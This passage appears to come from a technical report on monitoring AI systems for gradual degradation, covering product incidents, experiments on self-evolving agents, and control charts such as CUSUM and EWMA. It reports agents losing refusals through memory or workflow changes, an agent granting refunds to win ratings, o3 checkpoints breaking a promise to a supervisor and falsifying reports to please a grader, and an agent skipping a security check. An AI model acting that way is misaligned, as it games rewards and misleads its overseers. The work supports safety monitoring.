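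The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began after both had ended, so the three losses never occurred together. But each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. A series of separate changes can therefore look like gradual drift to users. Early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation.

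### When only the surroundings change

When a business builds its product on another company's model, an update to that model changes the product's answers even though the business's own code stays the same. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) counts both such updates and changes in what users ask as "model drift".

Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This shows that alerts often miss failures, but not that the failures were gradual. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and companies' postmortems, so they are not a representative sample. Bajaj also uses the term "AI system" broadly enough to include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software from 1999, which is one of the paper's leading examples.

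Bajaj cites a study by Pandey that is a better example of hidden change. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation, while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. An accuracy alert with any sensible threshold would not have triggered. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Pandey also checked Bajaj's classification of incidents.

There is less evidence of language models slowly getting worse because the world has changed. The locked models in Feng's tests, which lost accuracy over years of hospital records and Yelp reviews, are clearer examples of this.

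### Agents that change their own weights

The evidence on agents that update themselves comes from experiments. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

The experiment on weights shows the clearest gradual decline. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding problems and learns by solving them. Every ten steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to a set of harmful requests. This rate fell progressively in both models, even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

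Extra safety training afterwards repaired only part of the damage. In one of the self-trained models, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A team that planned to correct the drift after a long period of self-training might therefore be unable to undo it fully.

### Agents that change their memory or workflow

An agent's behaviour can change much faster through its memory. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on a large Qwen model summarise its experience over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once the summaries were in its memory. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate to 66.9%.

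Another experiment followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent seemed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. But the experiment tested safety only once every ten rounds, with ten questions each time. If the true rate of unsafe answers had risen from zero to 5%, a test would still have had about a 60% chance of finding none. The experiment is good evidence of a sudden collapse, but it can't rule out a smaller drift beforehand.

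Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents that had stored only harmless experience. They used seven models on web browsing and simulated household tasks, and measured how often each agent carried out harmful instructions. The rate rose for every model on every test. On one web test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

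The likely cause is that memories of successful tasks show an agent how to act but not when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues checked whether longer prompts were responsible instead by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On the same web test, GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with memories it had built up as it worked. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

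Zhao and colleagues tested agents that continuously updated their memory, checking them every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful instructions rose sharply early on and then stayed high. No model returned to its original level, and safety declined further in a longer run of more than 800 steps. After the early rise, an alert would need to compare the agent with a fixed reference, such as the same model without memories, to detect the full loss of safety.

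Changes to an agent's workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a program that rearranged a coding agent's steps over 20 iterations to improve the agent's test scores. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Shao and colleagues tested safety only at the start and end, so it is not known whether the refusal rate fell gradually or in one iteration.

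### When the acceptance check is the weak point

Self-updating agents usually check an update before keeping it, but the check may lack necessary information. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. With either of two updates, the agent reaches the destination with the same score and number of moves, but with one of them it knocks the sushi out of place. A check that uses only the score and number of moves must accept both updates or reject both, whatever its threshold.

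Duan and colleagues ran self-updating programs in six such game environments for ten generations. Under the original acceptance rule, 30.39% of the runs got worse at some point. In their alternative, they search for another update that gets exactly the same results on the check but behaves differently. They then run both updates from the same starting state and use a language model to judge which is less safe. This reduced the share of runs that got worse at some point to 0.43%, and none were worse at the end.

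The games are small enough for a computer to list the possible alternatives, which makes the method unusually effective. In the games, the chance of ranking a random harmful update as riskier than a random harmless one rose from 76% to 94%. In a harder test with memory notes for customer-service agents, it rose from 68% to 83%.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* also suggests that acceptance checks are unreliable. The check made when choosing an update agreed with later tests on new tasks only about 56% of the time. A more cautious rule reduced regressions but did not make the judgements more accurate. It could also preserve an outdated instruction after the rules of the task changed.

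Once an agent accepts a bad update, later updates may not remove it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure. Tampered test tasks led one agent to add an instruction to skip a standard security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

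### SAHOO's drift index

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how far a self-improving model has moved from its starting point. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 63 coding tasks, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions that test truthfulness. The model revised its work on each task for up to 20 cycles, with feedback from each cycle added to the next prompt. The experiment therefore tests repeated revision through prompts, a simpler case than a product that learns from its users.

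The Goal Drift Index (GDI) combines four comparisons between the original and current responses:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

To measure change in meaning, the semantic part turns each of the two responses into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the vectors' cosine similarity s, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The semantic score is (1 − s)/2. The lexical part compares how often each word or part of a word appears. The structural part averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1. The distributional part uses earth mover's distance to compare recent responses as a group with the original ones.

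If the four scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the index is 0.316, which is below the limit of 0.44 above which the cycles stop. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the limit using a small set of responses that people had labelled as showing substantial drift or not.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
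| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

On average, the index rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles, but it kept trending upwards on 68 of the 189 tasks. The average index for the truthfulness tasks stayed well below the limit, yet those tasks produced 170 violations of the rules that Sahoo and colleagues had set, more than half of them fabrications.

These results don't show that the safeguards prevented harmful drift, because there was no comparison run without them and the stopping rule itself helps keep the average below 0.44. The paper also gives incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the model's performance settled within 20 cycles.

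The index measures how much a model has changed from a fixed reference, the original model, not how good it is. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index may not reveal the problem. If the original model invents sources, a later version that invents them in the same way gets a score near zero, while one that has learned to admit uncertainty gets a higher score. An alert based on the index could then stop the improvement and leave the fault in place.

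### A trend across one training run

A model's reasons for behaving well can change while its behaviour on ordinary tests stays the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two kinds of model look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

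To test whether a model aims to please its grader or its users, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The model is "reward-seeking" if each copy follows the preference its documents gave the grader. The test correctly identified whom most specially trained models aimed to please, although it was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

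They applied it to four checkpoints, versions saved at successive stages of a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The balance between the two sides changed much less across checkpoints when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. This suggests that the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

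An honesty test compared an early and a late checkpoint of a model. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

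The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model chose whether to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the trend was weaker and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning more from the documents, and judged them less likely. The results come from one training run and from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so they don't measure a decline in the released product.

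### Gradual declines and sudden faults

| Case | Course of the decline | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | One jump | User feedback and internal signals, within two days |
| Claude, 2025 | Three sudden faults, one of which later spread | User reports, investigated after about three weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three separate steps | User reports over several weeks |
| Self-trained models, Shao and colleagues | Gradual over 200 steps | Safety test every 10 steps |
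| Customer-service agent, Shao and colleagues | Sudden, between rounds 50 and 60 | Safety test every 10 rounds |
| Agents with growing memories, Zhao and colleagues | Sharp rise in harmful behaviour, then a slower one | Safety test every 20 steps |
| o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues | Gradual on some tests | Purpose-built test on four checkpoints |

All three product incidents were sudden faults, and in both Claude cases the company was slow to recognise them. Gradual declines appeared only in experiments where researchers repeated the same test over many updates. This doesn't show that slow decline is rare in products, because sudden faults are more likely to be reported. Users notice a jump, and engineers can trace it to a change made on a particular day. A loss of a tenth of a point a week might never be reported.

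## Charts that judge each reading and charts that accumulate evidence

If no user reports a slow decline, the team has to find it in its own measurements. In the running example, the alert depends only on the latest week's accuracy. Manufacturers also look for small changes in noisy measurements, and since the 1950s they have had better methods that need no extra data. These methods combine each new reading with earlier ones, so a series of slightly low readings can raise an alarm even if none of them would alone.

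### Average run length

A monitor's run length, T, is the number of checks up to and including its first alarm. Because T depends on chance, statisticians compare monitors by its expected value, the average run length (ARL). A monitor has a different ARL for each state of the process:

ARL₀ = E[T] if nothing ever changes

ARL₁ = E[T] if a given change is present from the first check

ARL₀ is the average time to a false alarm, and ARL₁ is the average detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate as 1/ARL₀.

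The ARL is easy to calculate for a monitor that judges each reading alone. Suppose every check has the same chance p of raising an alarm. The first check always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it raises no alarm and the wait starts again. Therefore

ARL = 1 + (1 − p) × ARL, which gives ARL = 1/p

With limits three sigma above and below the reference, p is 0.0027 and ARL₀ is 370.

That average is a poor guide to when the next false alarm will come. With an ARL₀ of 370, half of all first false alarms come within about 256 checks, and one in ten comes within 39. A team that checks weekly has a 13% chance of a false alarm in its first year. Monitors that combine readings behave in much the same way when nothing has changed. Lucas and Saccucci (1990) found this for the EWMA chart in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*.

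An ARL is also measured in checks, not days. Running 370 checks takes seven years at one check a week, but 11 weeks at one check per update on Composer's five-hour cycle.

### The Shewhart chart

The American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. If xₜ is the reading at check t, μ₀ the reference and σ sigma, the usual version raises an alarm when

|xₜ − μ₀| > 3σ

After a lasting shift of δ sigmas, the chance of an alarm at each check is

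p = P(Z > 3 − δ) + P(Z < −3 − δ)

where Z is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a shift of half a sigma, p is 0.64% and the average delay is 155 checks. For one sigma, p is 2.28% and the delay is 44 checks.

If the classifier's accuracy in the running example dropped overnight by one sigma, from 92% to 90.6%, and stayed there, the weekly sample would contain five or six extra errors on average. The chart would take about ten months to raise an alarm, even though nearly every month's figures would be worse than they should be. Xie and colleagues call this weakness "information loss", because the chart ignores past readings.

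### Extra rules for runs of readings

One way to use past readings is to look for suspicious patterns on a Shewhart chart. The best-known patterns come from a 1956 handbook by the Western Electric Company. Its rules raise an alarm at a single reading beyond three sigma, and also in any of these cases, if the readings are on the same side of the reference:

- two out of three consecutive readings are more than two sigma away
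- four out of five are more than one sigma away
- eight in a row are on that side at all

A small shift makes all these patterns more likely, so checking for them makes the chart more sensitive, but they also occur by chance. In a stable process, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the reference, like a coin toss. The first run of eight heads or eight tails takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 tosses on average, so the eight-in-a-row rule causes more false alarms than the three-sigma limits do.

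With all four rules in use, a stable process produces a false alarm about every 92 checks, according to calculations in Champ and Woodall's *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987). For weekly checks, that is one every 21 months instead of one every seven years. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring a process after its reference has been set, warns that such false alarms can lead to unnecessary adjustments. In a self-updating system, that could mean rolling back a good update.

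### The EWMA chart

In 1959, S. W. Roberts proposed plotting an exponentially weighted moving average of the readings:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ₀

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest reading. If λ is 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%, so the weight roughly halves every three checks. If λ is 1, earlier readings have no weight and the chart is a Shewhart chart.

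Averaging cancels some of the noise. The standard deviation of zₜ soon settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is a third of σ when λ is 0.2. The limits can therefore be much closer to the reference. The chart raises an alarm when

|zₜ − μ₀| > Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, ARL₀ is 465 and the limits are 0.98 sigma from the reference. In the running example, the alarm would go off when the smoothed accuracy fell below 90.7%, while a single reading has to fall below 87.9%.

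After a lasting drop of one sigma, the smoothed accuracy moves towards a level just past the limit, and the chart takes ten checks on average to raise an alarm. After a drop of half a sigma, the smoothed accuracy settles only halfway to the limit, so an alarm also requires some readings that are low by chance and takes 40 checks on average.

A smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory and makes it better at catching small shifts. Lucas and Saccucci calculated that, for an ARL₀ of 500, the best λ is about 0.05 for catching a shift of half a sigma, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma, and about 0.7 for three.

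### The CUSUM chart

The CUSUM chart, or cumulative sum chart, is slightly older. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954. Let yₜ be the number of sigmas by which a reading is worse than the reference. The chart tracks

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. The formula has two parts that a simple running total lacks: the allowance k, which it subtracts at every check, and the reset, which stops the sum from going below zero.

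*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains the need for both by starting with a simple running total of deviations. Even if nothing has changed, random deviations make the total wander further from zero. Its standard deviation is ten sigma after 100 checks and keeps growing, so the total would eventually cross any fixed limit. Subtracting k at every check pulls the sum down unless the readings are worse than the reference by more than k on average.

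The allowance pulls the sum down during good weeks, and the reset prevents that from offsetting a later decline. With k = 0.5 and no reset, 100 good weeks would bring the sum down to about −50. If accuracy then fell by one sigma, the sum would rise by about 0.5 a week and take about 110 weeks to reach a limit of 5.

The best value of k is half the shift that the team wants to catch. To see why, compare how likely a reading y is if the process has shifted by δ sigmas, f₁(y), with how likely it is if nothing has changed, f₀(y). For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of the ratio is

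log[f₁(y)/f₀(y)] = −(y − δ)²/2 + y²/2 = δ(y − δ/2)

This is positive when y is above δ/2 and negative when it is below, so a reading supports the shift only if it lies more than halfway from the old average to the new one. Summing y − δ/2 over the readings gives the total evidence, apart from the constant factor δ.

To catch changes in both directions, a team runs two sums, one for readings that are too low and one for readings that are too high. The false-alarm rates add:

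1/ARL = 1/ARL(up) + 1/ARL(down)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each sum alone has an ARL₀ of 931, and the two together have an ARL₀ of 465. In the running example, the team needs only the sum that detects drops.

### A CUSUM by hand

In the running example, a sample of 400 messages contains 32 errors on average, and sigma is 5.43 errors. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the allowance is 2.7 errors and the limit is 27.1. Each week, the team adds the number of errors to the previous sum, subtracts 34.7 (the average plus the allowance), and replaces any negative result with zero.

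Suppose the classifier's accuracy drops by one sigma after week 3 and stays there, raising the expected number of errors from 32 to 37.4. The error counts below are invented. The last column is their EWMA with λ = 0.2, which triggers an alarm above 37.3.

| Week | Errors | Errors minus 34.7 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 32.6 |
| 2 | 27 | −7.7 | 0 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 33 | −1.7 | 0 | 31.8 |
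| 4 | 41 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 36 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 33 | −1.7 | 5.9 | 33.9 |
| 7 | 44 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 39 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 43 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 37.7 |

Both charts raise an alarm in week 10, the seventh week after the drop, which is a little faster than the average of ten weeks. A Shewhart chart would raise an alarm only if a single week had at least 49 errors, and the worst week had 44.

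The CUSUM also helps with the investigation by estimating when the change began and how large it is. Bourazas takes the check after the last zero as the start of the change, which here is week 4. The textbook chapter estimates the new average by dividing the final sum by the number of checks since that zero, then adding back the reference and the allowance. This gives 29.1/7 + 34.7 = 38.9 errors, or an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with a true figure of 90.6%. The estimate tends to exaggerate the drop, because an alarm is more likely just after some unlucky weeks. An engineer can still look for updates released around week 4.

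These calculations treat error counts as normally distributed. Bourazas also gives an exact version for counts. With that version, the team would subtract 34.6 errors a week instead of 34.7, so the approximation makes little difference here.

### Run lengths of the three charts

The following run lengths come from the textbook chapter. They are for charts with limits on both sides, with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938 for the EWMA chart and k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM chart.

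| Lasting shift | In the running example | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 0.7 points | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 1.4 points | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 2.7 points | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 4.1 points | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 sigma | 5.4 points | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect shifts of up to one sigma about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and they produce fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of three sigma or more, but by less than one check.

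An EWMA chart can detect even large shifts almost as quickly as a Shewhart chart. With λ = 0.4 and the same ARL₀ of 370, it detects a three-sigma shift in 1.95 checks, compared with 2.00 for the Shewhart chart, and a one-sigma shift in 12.7 checks, compared with 44. It is slower only for shifts of about four sigma or more, and then only by a fraction of a check.

The chapter also runs the charts on a simulated series of 15 readings whose average rises by about 1.3 sigma from the eighth reading on. The EWMA chart raises an alarm at the third shifted reading and the CUSUM at the fifth. The Shewhart limits raise none, though a rule that flags seven consecutive readings on one side of the centre line would have caught the change at the seventh shifted reading. One series isn't enough evidence to rank the EWMA chart above the CUSUM. Lucas and Saccucci compared the two over a wide range of settings,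 found little practical difference, and advised organisations to keep using whichever chart they already had.

### Siegmund's approximation

A team that wants other settings can estimate the run lengths with a formula that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985. For a CUSUM that looks for changes in one direction,

ARL₀ ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

The 1.166 corrects for the sum jumping past its boundaries instead of landing exactly on them. For a lasting shift of δ sigmas, Bourazas replaces k with k − δ, because the average reading is then δ sigmas worse. If k − δ is zero, the formula reduces to b².

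With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166, and the formula gives (476.3 − 7.2)/0.5 = 938 checks if nothing has changed. *XCHART Statement*, a documentation page for the SAS statistics software, lists run lengths calculated by a more exact method.

| Lasting shift | Siegmund's formula | SAS table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 938 | 931 |
| 0.25 sigma | 141.9 | 141.7 |
| 0.5 sigma | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 sigma | 10.3 | 10.4 |
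| 2 sigma | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The formula is within 1% for shifts of up to one sigma and about 3% too low for two.

A team that cares more about half-sigma shifts would set the allowance k to 0.25 and raise h to about 8.4 to keep the ARL₀ at 931. The average delay for a half-sigma shift would then fall from 38 checks to about 30, while the delay for a one-sigma shift would rise from 10.4 to about 12.

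To design a chart, a team decides how often it can accept a false alarm and how large a shift it needs to catch. Suppose the team in the running example can accept one false alarm every 500 weeks. Bourazas's table gives h = 4.389 for k = 0.5, and Siegmund's formula then gives a delay of about nine weeks for a drop of one sigma. If the team wants to catch a drop of half a sigma, k is 0.25, h is 7.267 and the delay is about 26 weeks.

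### Why rarer false alarms cost little delay

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer but delays real alarms only slightly. The SAS documentation gives figures showing this for k = 0.5 and a sum in one direction.

| Limit h | Checks between false alarms | Delay after a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Raising h by 1 multiplies the average time between false alarms (ARL₀) by about 2.7 and adds two checks to the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift. If nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the sum down by 0.5 a check on average, so the sum reaches h only if random variation pushes it up for long enough. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as h rises. After a one-sigma shift, the sum rises by 0.5 a check on average, so it takes two more checks to climb each extra unit of h. The delay is therefore proportional to h and grows only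 with the logarithm of ARL₀.

For a CUSUM tuned to the actual shift, Xie and colleagues give the general relationship when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ log(ARL₀) / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence for a change that one reading provides after the change has happened. For a shift of δ sigmas in normally distributed readings, D = δ²/2. The formula leaves out constant terms, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting exact delays. With an ARL₀ of 931 and a one-sigma shift, it gives a delay of 13.7 checks instead of the correct 10.4.

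For a one-sigma shift, D is 0.5, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds log(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 checks, to the CUSUM's detection delay. The same improvement adds far more delay to a Shewhart chart. In the running example, the Shewhart chart's alert on drops has an ARL₀ of 741 weeks and takes 44 weeks to catch a one-sigma drop. Moving the limit far enough to multiply the ARL₀ by ten would raise the delay to about 240 weeks. The CUSUM's smaller increase in delay matters most to a team that runs many charts at once and needs each of them to produce very few false alarms.

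The size of the shift affects the delay much more than the false-alarm rate does. Because D depends on the square of δ, halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. Xie and colleagues cite a theorem that no monitoring method can have a shorter delay than log(ARL₀)/D, apart from terms that become negligible when false alarms are very rare.

### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

A chart could react quickly to changes present at the first check but slowly to later ones, so the average delay from the first check is not enough for a fair comparison. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) therefore uses a stricter criterion, which is the average delay after a change that begins at the worst possible time and follows the worst possible readings. The best chart has the shortest such delay among all those with at least the required ARL₀.

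A CUSUM does well on this criterion because of the reset. At worst, earlier readings leave the sum at zero, where it started, so the worst-case delay for a one-sigma shift is the 10.4 checks in the table.

Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no other method using the same readings has a shorter worst-case delay for the shift the CUSUM was designed to catch. Xie and colleagues add that this holds at any false-alarm rate after a slight change to the formula.

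Bourazas makes the broader claim that the CUSUM has the shortest ARL₁ of all charts with the same ARL₀. Lucas and Saccucci's figures show why the worst-case condition matters. They compared a CUSUM with an EWMA chart (λ = 0.133), both with an ARL₀ of 465. Starting from the reference, the EWMA chart caught a one-sigma shift in 10.1 checks, slightly faster than the CUSUM's 10.4. But it took 13.3 checks if earlier readings had pushed its average almost to the opposite limit. For a quarter-sigma shift, again starting from the reference, the EWMA chart took 116 checks and the CUSUM 139, though this CUSUM was not designed to catch a shift that small.

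Bourazas shows that a Shewhart chart with an upper limit of three sigma is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. Since k should be half the shift to be detected, this chart is best for catching a shift of six sigma, or about eight percentage points in the running example. That is far too large a shift to target when the decline is gradual.

Newer charts often look better than they are because their designers test only changes that begin with the first reading. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reviewed dozens of proposals, many of which feed the output of one chart into another, and found that the added complexity had no benefit over ordinary EWMA and CUSUM charts in fair comparisons.

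One design they criticise tracks the average of all readings since monitoring began, so the longer a system has worked well, the longer the chart takes to detect a decline. Suppose the chart raises an alarm when that average is three standard errors from the reference, and accuracy drops by one standard deviation. The alarm comes about 35 weeks after the drop if the system had 100 good weeks before it, and about 65 weeks after if it had 400.

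### Head starts and restarts

After an alarm, a team may roll back an update or try another fix, then restart the chart. Because the fix may not have worked, Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982 restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this head start of 2.5 cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the ARL₀ of the two-sided chart falls only from 465 to 430. If the fix worked, the allowance removes the head start within about five checks, and the chart then behaves as if it had started from zero.

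A head start helps only with problems that are present at the restart. It also makes sense when a team first turns on a monitor and can't be sure the system is healthy.

Restarting the chart after every routine update would remove its main advantage. If the classifier is updated every week and the team resets the sum to zero each time, the sum will never contain more than one reading. To raise an alarm, that reading would have to be 5.5 sigma worse than the reference, a drop of about 7.5 percentage points. With a head start of 2.5 at every update, it would have to be three sigma worse, which is the Shewhart limit. To catch a decline spread over many updates, the team has to carry the sum over from one version to the next and keep the same reference.

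### Running a Shewhart chart alongside

The CUSUM is slower than a Shewhart chart to catch large shifts, so many teams run the two together, as Lucas proposed in 1982. Suppose a fault lowers the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87% overnight. The next sample would contain about 52 errors. A Shewhart chart with a three-sigma limit would have about a 70% chance of raising an alarm that week. A CUSUM that stood at zero would have only about an 8% chance, though it would probably raise an alarm the week after.

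The two charts' false alarms add up. If they occurred independently, a CUSUM with an ARL₀ of 465 and a Shewhart chart with an ARL₀ of 370 would together produce a false alarm about every 206 checks. To reduce false alarms when adding Shewhart limits to an EWMA chart with an ARL₀ of 500, Lucas and Saccucci recommend setting the limits at 4 to 4.5 sigma instead of 3. A stable process crosses four-sigma limits about once in 15,800 checks, so adding them to the CUSUM would reduce its ARL₀ only to about 450. But using four-sigma instead of three-sigma limits would lower the chance of catching the five-point fault in the first week from 70% to about 40%.

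A single bad reading can also distort these charts, for example if a new reviewer misunderstands the grading rules for a week. A reading four sigma worse than the reference adds 3.5 to the CUSUM, most of the way to a limit of 5. Lucas and Saccucci describe a rule that leaves out a single reading more than about four sigma from the reference but raises an alarm for two in a row. They advise against using it routinely, because extreme readings are a sign of quality problems.

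### Assumptions behind the run lengths

The run lengths above assume that the team knows the true reference and sigma, that the readings are independent, and that the change is a single lasting step.

Small departures from these conditions can make false alarms much more frequent. A reference based on the average of 25 weekly readings is typically wrong by 0.2 sigma, or 0.27 percentage points. If it is too high by that amount, the chart gives a false alarm every 199 weeks instead of every 938, according to Siegmund's formula. Bourazas shows that if half of each week's deviation carries over into the next, a CUSUM designed for a false alarm every 200 checks produces one every 38.

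The classifier in the running example also violates the assumption that the shift happens in a single step. It loses 0.1 points a week, or about 0.07 sigma, so the shift keeps growing while the chart accumulates evidence, and no single value of k stays equal to half the shift.

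## Slow ramps and the smallest drift that can be caught

A steady decline, or ramp, is harder to monitor than a single lasting drop. After a drop, every reading provides the same evidence on average. During a ramp, the first readings provide almost none and later ones provide more, but the system gets worse in the meantime. In the running example, the ramp's rate, r, is about 0.074 sigma per check.

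### How evidence and harm grow

A reading taken after a shift of δ sigmas provides δ²/2 of evidence on average. At check t of a ramp, the shift is rt, so the total evidence after t checks is

r²(1² + 2² + … + t²)/2 ≈ r²t³/6

For the classifier, this is about 1.0 after ten weeks and 7.8 after twenty. An alarm needs roughly log(ARL₀) of evidence, which is 6.8 for a chart that averages one false alarm every 931 weeks.

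Suppose the classifier handles 10,000 messages a week. The ramp causes 10 extra errors in the first week, 20 in the second and so on, for a total of 550 after ten weeks and 2,100 after twenty. Doubling the time gives about eight times the evidence but about four times the harm.

A slower ramp takes longer to detect but lowers accuracy less before the alarm. Because evidence depends on r²t³, a ramp that is ten times slower takes about 4.6 times as long to produce the same evidence. By then, accuracy has fallen less than half as far as it would have under the faster ramp.

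### A formula for the CUSUM's delay

Without noise, a CUSUM would stay at zero until the shift exceeded the allowance, k. A shift that grows by r per check reaches k after k/r checks.

From then on, the sum grows by a little more at every check. After s further checks, the shift exceeds the allowance by rs, and the sum is approximately rs²/2. It reaches the alarm limit, h, when s = √(2h/r), so the total delay is

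delay ≈ k/r + √(2h/r)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the classifier's ramp takes 6.8 weeks to exceed the allowance and another 11.6 to reach the limit, or about 18 weeks in total.

With the alert set three sigma below 92%, the chance of an alarm at week t is P(Z > 3 − rt). Multiplying the weekly chances of no alarm gives a median delay of 24 weeks, well before true accuracy reaches the limit in week 41.

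Grading 1,600 cases a week instead of 400 halves sigma, which doubles r to 0.147. This cuts the first part of the CUSUM's delay in half, but shortens the second part only by a factor of √2.

| Cases graded a week | Chart | Approximate delay | Extra errors by then | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Three-sigma alert on drops | 24 weeks (median) | 3,000 | 741 |
| 400 | CUSUM | 18 weeks (noise-free) | 1,710 | 931 |
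| 1,600 | Three-sigma alert on drops | 14 weeks (median) | 1,050 | 741 |
| 1,600 | CUSUM | 12 weeks (noise-free) | 780 | 931 |

The CUSUM detects the drift six weeks sooner than the simple alert at no extra cost when reviewers grade 400 cases, but only two weeks sooner when they grade 1,600. The simple alert with 1,600 cases is faster than the CUSUM with 400.

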